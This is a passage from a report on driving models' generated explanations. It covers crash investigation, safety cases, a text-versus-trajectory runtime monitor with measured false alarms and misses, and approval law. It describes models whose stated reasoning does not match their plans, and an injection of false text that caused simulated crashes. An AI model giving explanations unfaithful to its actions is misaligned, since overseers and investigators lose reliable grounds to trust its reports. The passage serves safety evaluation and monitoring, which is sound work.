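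It could also mislead an investigator. The sentence suggests that the model recognised the danger and decided to stop, so the brakes must have failed. But there are at least six possible explanations, and most of the evidence needed to separate them is in the ordinary logs:

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The text came too late | The car had too little distance left to stop |
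| The log paired the text with the wrong plan | Times or identifiers do not match |
| The car did not carry out the plan | The plan stops before the crossing, but the brake commands or wheel speeds do not follow it |
| The plan misjudged the distance | The planned stopping point is beyond the pedestrian |
| A later plan replaced the first one | The first plan stops, but the next one continues |
| The planner did not follow the text | The plan that accompanies the text continues at 10 metres per second |

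The timing of the text is easy to check. Two seconds before impact, the car is 20 metres away and can stop by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the text had first appeared half a second before impact, with 5 metres left, stopping would have required 10 metres per second squared. Police estimated that the Volvo in Tempe could brake at about 9 on average. In that case, the text could have described the model's decision faithfully, but the decision would have come too late to stop the car before impact.

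Investigators would need the trajectories as well as the text to check whether the plan later changed. The text may stay the same when the plan changes, so a log that repeats "stop for the pedestrian" ten times does not show that all ten plans included a stop.

If the logs rule out the first five causes and the plan itself continued through the crossing, the investigators still need to explain why the planner did not follow the text. An exact replay would reproduce both the sentence and the plan, which would confirm that the mismatch came from the model and not from a damaged log. But the replay could not identify what went wrong inside the model, because it would reproduce the mismatch whatever the cause.

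Next, they could keep the original text and images and generate the trajectory 100 times with different seeds. If the car stopped in 97 of the planned trajectories, the crash would have resulted from an unusual random draw. If it kept going in 97, the fault would be systematic, and using a fixed seed would not make the car safer.

Investigators could then replace the text to test whether the planner was responding to it at all. Inserting "the road is clear, keep speed" would reveal very little, because the plan already kept its speed. A more forceful instruction, such as "brake now and stop before the crossing", would be a better test. If the new plan stopped the car, the planner could respond to text, and the original wording may have had too little effect. If the new plan still kept the car moving, the text probably had little influence in this scene. To check that the procedure works,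 the investigators would also need to insert the same instruction in a scene where it is known to change the plan.

Even a clear result from this test would leave part of the crash unexplained. If the text did not affect the plan, something else made the car continue. Perhaps the planner was following another car that had just driven over the crossing. The investigators could erase that car from the images and check whether the planner now produced a plan to stop. For comparison, they could erase an irrelevant object of a similar size. They could also erase the pedestrian. If that changed the text but not the plan, it would be evidence that she had affected only the text.

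Suppose that the forceful instruction and the removal of the other car each changed the plan to a stop. The investigators would then have two contributing causes: the planner gave too little weight to the text and too much to the vehicle ahead. Exponent similarly called the Cruise car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of its second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. A separate model that read the log could have suggested either cause, but its explanation would not have shown that either one affected the plan.

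The generated text can also be a cause of the crash. Suppose the log contains "the road is clear, accelerate" and the car hits a pedestrian. If replacing that sentence with "stop for the pedestrian" makes the model plan a stop, the false text probably contributed to the crash. Nguyen and colleagues caused crashes of this kind in a simulator. Investigators would need the exact words from the log, because a regenerated text might not contain the error.

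## Can generated explanations support safety approval?

Unlike a crash investigator, who works backwards from one event, an approval authority has to judge in advance whether a car is safe enough to drive itself. Companies increasingly present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and an argument that connects the two. According to HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the argument must explain why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims.

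Suppose a company claims that its car gives way to pedestrians at zebra crossings in daylight. It tests the car at 300 crossings, and the car gives way every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The tests are therefore good evidence that the car fails less than 1% of the time at crossings like these. But the company still has to argue that the car will meet similar crossings in service. If a vehicle ahead also slowed at most of the test crossings, the car may only have been copying it.

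At every crossing, the model also wrote "slow down for the pedestrian". The company might present these sentences as evidence that the pedestrians caused the car to slow, and that the car would therefore slow for them even with no vehicle ahead. That argument works only if the sentences are causally faithful.

### Four uses of a rationale

Other uses of the text in a safety case need less:

| Use | Property it needs |
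|---|---|
| Checking each plan while the car drives | Text-action consistency, measured reliably |
| Finding and sorting failures in testing | Enough grounding and consistency to give engineers useful leads |
| Showing that the model recognised hazards | Grounding |
| Informing users or authorities | Grounding and consistency for what the car is doing, causal faithfulness for why |

A runtime check compares the text with the trajectory and raises an alarm if they disagree. It can work even if the text does not influence the driving. If the text calls for a stop and the trajectory does not include one, at least one of them is probably wrong.

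A consistency check can be less useful when the decision strongly influences the plan. Commit2Drive's plans almost always followed a forced decision to accelerate, even at red lights, so nearly all of them would have passed the check.

Testers can use the generated text to group scenes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj grouped their 1,996 scenes by the action in Alpamayo-R1's text on clean images, including 475 scenes of following a vehicle and 302 of obeying signals. On clean images, the model planned most accurately when following a vehicle, with an average displacement error of 1.75 metres. But under disturbance, this group's error rose by up to 0.34 metres, one of the largest increases, which the overall average would not have shown.

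The index can also misfile a failure. If the model misses a red light and outputs "keep lane", the scene is filed under ordinary lane keeping. Engineers can correct this by checking a sample of entries against the video, so errors in the text take time to fix but need not distort the safety case.

A company could test whether a model recognises hazards by counting how often its text mentions a pedestrian in scenes labelled as containing one. It would also need scenes without pedestrians, because a model that always mentioned one would otherwise score 100%. Even a good result would not show that the model used the pedestrian to plan. The planner might also have taken into account a pedestrian that the text left out. In Foutter and colleagues' tests with added hazards, the trajectory responded properly more often than the text did.

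Balcombe's (2023) slides, *Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, present the Molly problem as a reason for safety cases. They distinguish the intended behaviour that an authority approves, based on tests and simulation, from the actual behaviour that it monitors on the road. Generated text could help an authority understand either one. But "the car is stopping because of the pedestrian" describes both the car's behaviour and its cause, and the claim about the cause needs separate evidence.

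### A monitor that compares text and plan

Yu and colleagues built and tested a runtime check for Alpamayo-1.5 in three versions:

- The rule-based version matches about 200 phrases in the text to thresholds on the trajectory.
- The ego-frame version gives a judge model the text and points from the trajectory, measured from the car's starting position and heading. The judge scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
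- The lane-aware version also gives the judge the car's distance from the lane centre at each point, calculated from a detailed map.

The lane data help the judge to tell an ordinary bend from a lane change or a nudge.

The researchers tested all three versions on the 100 reliable texts from their human audit, 26 of which did not match their trajectories. They scored each version with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of mismatches that the monitor catches. In one run, the lane-aware version raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, and missed 5 mismatches:

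precision = 21 / 25 = 0.84

recall = 21 / 26 ≈ 0.81

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.82

A perfect monitor would have an F1 score of 1. A monitor that raised an alarm for every plan would catch all 26 mismatches, but its precision would be only 0.26, giving an F1 of 0.41. The rule-based version had an F1 of 0.38, lower than if it had raised an alarm every time.

Adding lane data improved the results for all four judges:

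| Judge | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | Consistent plans wrongly flagged, without and with lane data (of 74) | Typical time per plan with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28, 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16, 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15, 4 | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28, 22 | 0.10 s |

The small model Qwen3.5-4B did better with lane data than the much larger Opus 5.5 did without them. Yu and colleagues also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the lane data, so the gain reflects both changes.

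Some remaining errors came from judges reading the text too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. Judges also had trouble with "keep distance" because they received no data on where the vehicle ahead was.

### False alarms and missed hazards

An alarm can correctly identify a mismatch even when the plan is safe. In the run with Opus 5.5, 18 of the 25 alarms were for plans that people had judged safe, and 7 were for unsafe plans. Across the four judges, the lane-aware version flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe plans.

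Better judges can't solve this. If a monitor detected all 26 mismatches and nothing else, 19 of its 26 alarms would still be for safe plans. It would also miss 2 of the 9 unsafe plans, because those two matched their text. The lane-aware version caught the other 7 with every judge.

Two simple monitors that didn't use the text did worse. One, which detects unusual camera images, caught at most 3 of the 9 unsafe plans. The other, which raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds, caught 4 but also flagged 33 safe plans. Yu and colleagues describe the two monitors as reference points and say that stronger ones of this kind may catch more.

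The test also left out the 50 texts that people had judged unreliable, which came with 8 of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. On the road, nobody would be there to remove unreliable texts, so the monitor would need another program to screen them.

If a model plans ten times a second, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of safe plans would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, this raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

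The right alarm threshold depends on what the alarm does. When the lane-aware version raised an alarm only for the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, but it caught 27% to 42% of mismatches. This threshold might suit an alarm that makes the car pull over. Raising an alarm for any score up to 4 caught at least 88% of mismatches, but most of the alarms were wrong. That would suit a test programme in which engineers review flagged plans later.

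Slow judging is another obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes 3.75 seconds to judge a plan, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 37.5 metres. Qwen3.5-4B takes longer than the 6.4 seconds the plan covers. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, almost keeps up with the planner but was the least accurate judge with lane data.

All these tests used recorded plans. They show that the monitor can detect mismatches, but not that a car would be safer if it acted on the alarms.

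### What approval laws require

None of the main legal regimes for automated cars appears to require generated explanations as a general condition of approval. They mostly require explanations from the company rather than from the driving model.

| Law or practice | Position in late 2026 | Explanations from the model | Other transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft, not in force | Not among its main requirements | Safety case and reports from service |
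| EU type approval | In force | Not required | Safety concept, validation results and data from use |
| EU AI Act | In force, but few provisions apply directly to vehicles | Not required for vehicles | May shape future vehicle rules |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed rules to follow | Not required | Companies must provide safety information |
| US federal practice | No approval before sale | Not required | Crash reports and voluntary guidance |

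A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer sells it. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries without it, such as the United States.

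In *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), ERTICO expected the regulation to enter into force in late July. But the official United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries object. A country that objects is not bound by it.

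According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts require the company to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company does this through a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. In a Federal Register notice, NHTSA listed the main requirements of the draft global text, including safe interaction with users, a safety management system, credible testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The list doesn't include a running explanation of the car's decisions, but it gives only headings, so the text could still contain narrower duties to inform passengers.

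A general requirement to generate text would also fit poorly with the regulation's approach, which Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls technology-neutral. A planner that produces no text could hardly comply.

The UK has proposed guidance under which the manufacturer should explain how it applies the standard of a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Engineers would provide that explanation, which would describe their method. Under another proposal for the same guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, each safety case must fit the particular system and be judged on its merits. A company could therefore include generated text as evidence, but would have to argue for the text's value.

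EU type approval already covers fully automated vehicles. The recitals of the EU's 2022 regulation call for a safety management system and for criteria to assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test results. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use. They can fulfil these duties to inform the authority without any text from the driving model.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets transparency requirements for high-risk AI, but Article 2(2) exempts systems covered by vehicle type approval from most of the Act. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle laws. The Act therefore does not impose a transparency duty on cars, but it could lead to one later.

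Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for each one. Safety principles issued under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act lets the government require companies to share information, and makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances. A company that submitted generated explanations it knew to be misleading could therefore be prosecuted.

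In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and some states require permits for driverless cars. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on future guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027. Manufacturers would not have to follow the guidance to sell their vehicles.

### What the technical standards add

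Companies can use technical standards to structure a safety case, although the standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, comes closest to the safety cases described above. It requires a documented argument and lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument should consider, but it doesn't require the product to explain its actions. A company that relied on generated text would have to justify that choice like any other.

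ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in fog. The standard requires analysis and testing of such weaknesses but does not require explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that a model's stated reasoning would still help engineers who certify software under it. They also found that the text sounds equally confident with clean and degraded images, which is one reason engineers would need to test it.

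ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety-related AI in road vehicles. It calls for a safety argument that addresses matters such as the training data, the model's known weaknesses and its behaviour after release. Explainability can support that argument, but the document does not require a natural-language explanation for each manoeuvre.

IEEE 7001 is different because its subject is transparency. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require only documentation or training material, while higher levels require that a user can ask why the system has just done something or what it would do in another situation. The standard describes how to specify and measure these levels but does not set one level for every car.

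It also defines transparent information as honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. A fluent post-hoc rationalisation would not meet this definition, even if users liked it. A car with no generated text could still reach some of the levels through good manuals and records.

### Text as evidence, or a separate check on the path?

Mayumu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of current driving models "cannot be relied upon for safety assurance" and call for independent checks. Their measurements have serious weaknesses, but the better human audit by Yu and colleagues also supports caution. It found that a third of the texts were unreliable before anyone compared them with the trajectory.

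The independent check that Mayumu and colleagues propose has two parts. A smaller vision-language model would check the text and trajectory, and a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would take over when that model was unsure. One of these rules sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car's maximum acceleration during its response time ρ is a, and its minimum braking rate afterwards is b. The maximum braking rate of the vehicle ahead is B. If both travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 25.7 metres. A plan that leaves 20 metres fails regardless of the generated explanation.

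This kind of check can catch an unsafe plan that matches its text, which a consistency monitor will miss. But it depends on accurate positions and speeds. If the perception system overlooks the vehicle ahead, the check can't apply its rule to that vehicle. An independent check therefore needs its own perception as well as its own rules, so that a single perception error doesn't cause both the planner and the check to fail.

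Generated text can sometimes fill a gap in such a check. Suppose a checker has data on nearby vehicles but none on traffic lights. The driving model outputs "stop for the red light" but plans to continue through the junction. The checker accepts the plan because it keeps a safe distance from every vehicle, but the mismatch between the text and the plan reveals a possible problem.

It is reasonable to use a driving model's generated explanations to raise extra alarms, but not to switch off other ones. If a distance rule predicts a collision and the text reads "the road is clear", the car should not dismiss the warning. For safety approval, a mismatch between the text and the planned path can justify further testing, but agreement between them should not replace tests of where the car goes.

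A company that makes stronger claims about its explanations needs stronger evidence. If it uses the text as a runtime monitor, it should report missed hazards and false alarms on representative drives, and test what the car does after an alarm. To support a claim that the car brakes because of pedestrians, it needs to change the scene, with suitable controls, and measure the effect on braking. If it also claims that the text controls the braking, it needs to change the text and measure the same effect.

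This evidence would apply only to the version tested. A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs validating again. This matters for explanations too, because false text affected Alpamayo-1.5's plans much more than Alpamayo-R1's, so testing one model would have been a poor guide to the other.
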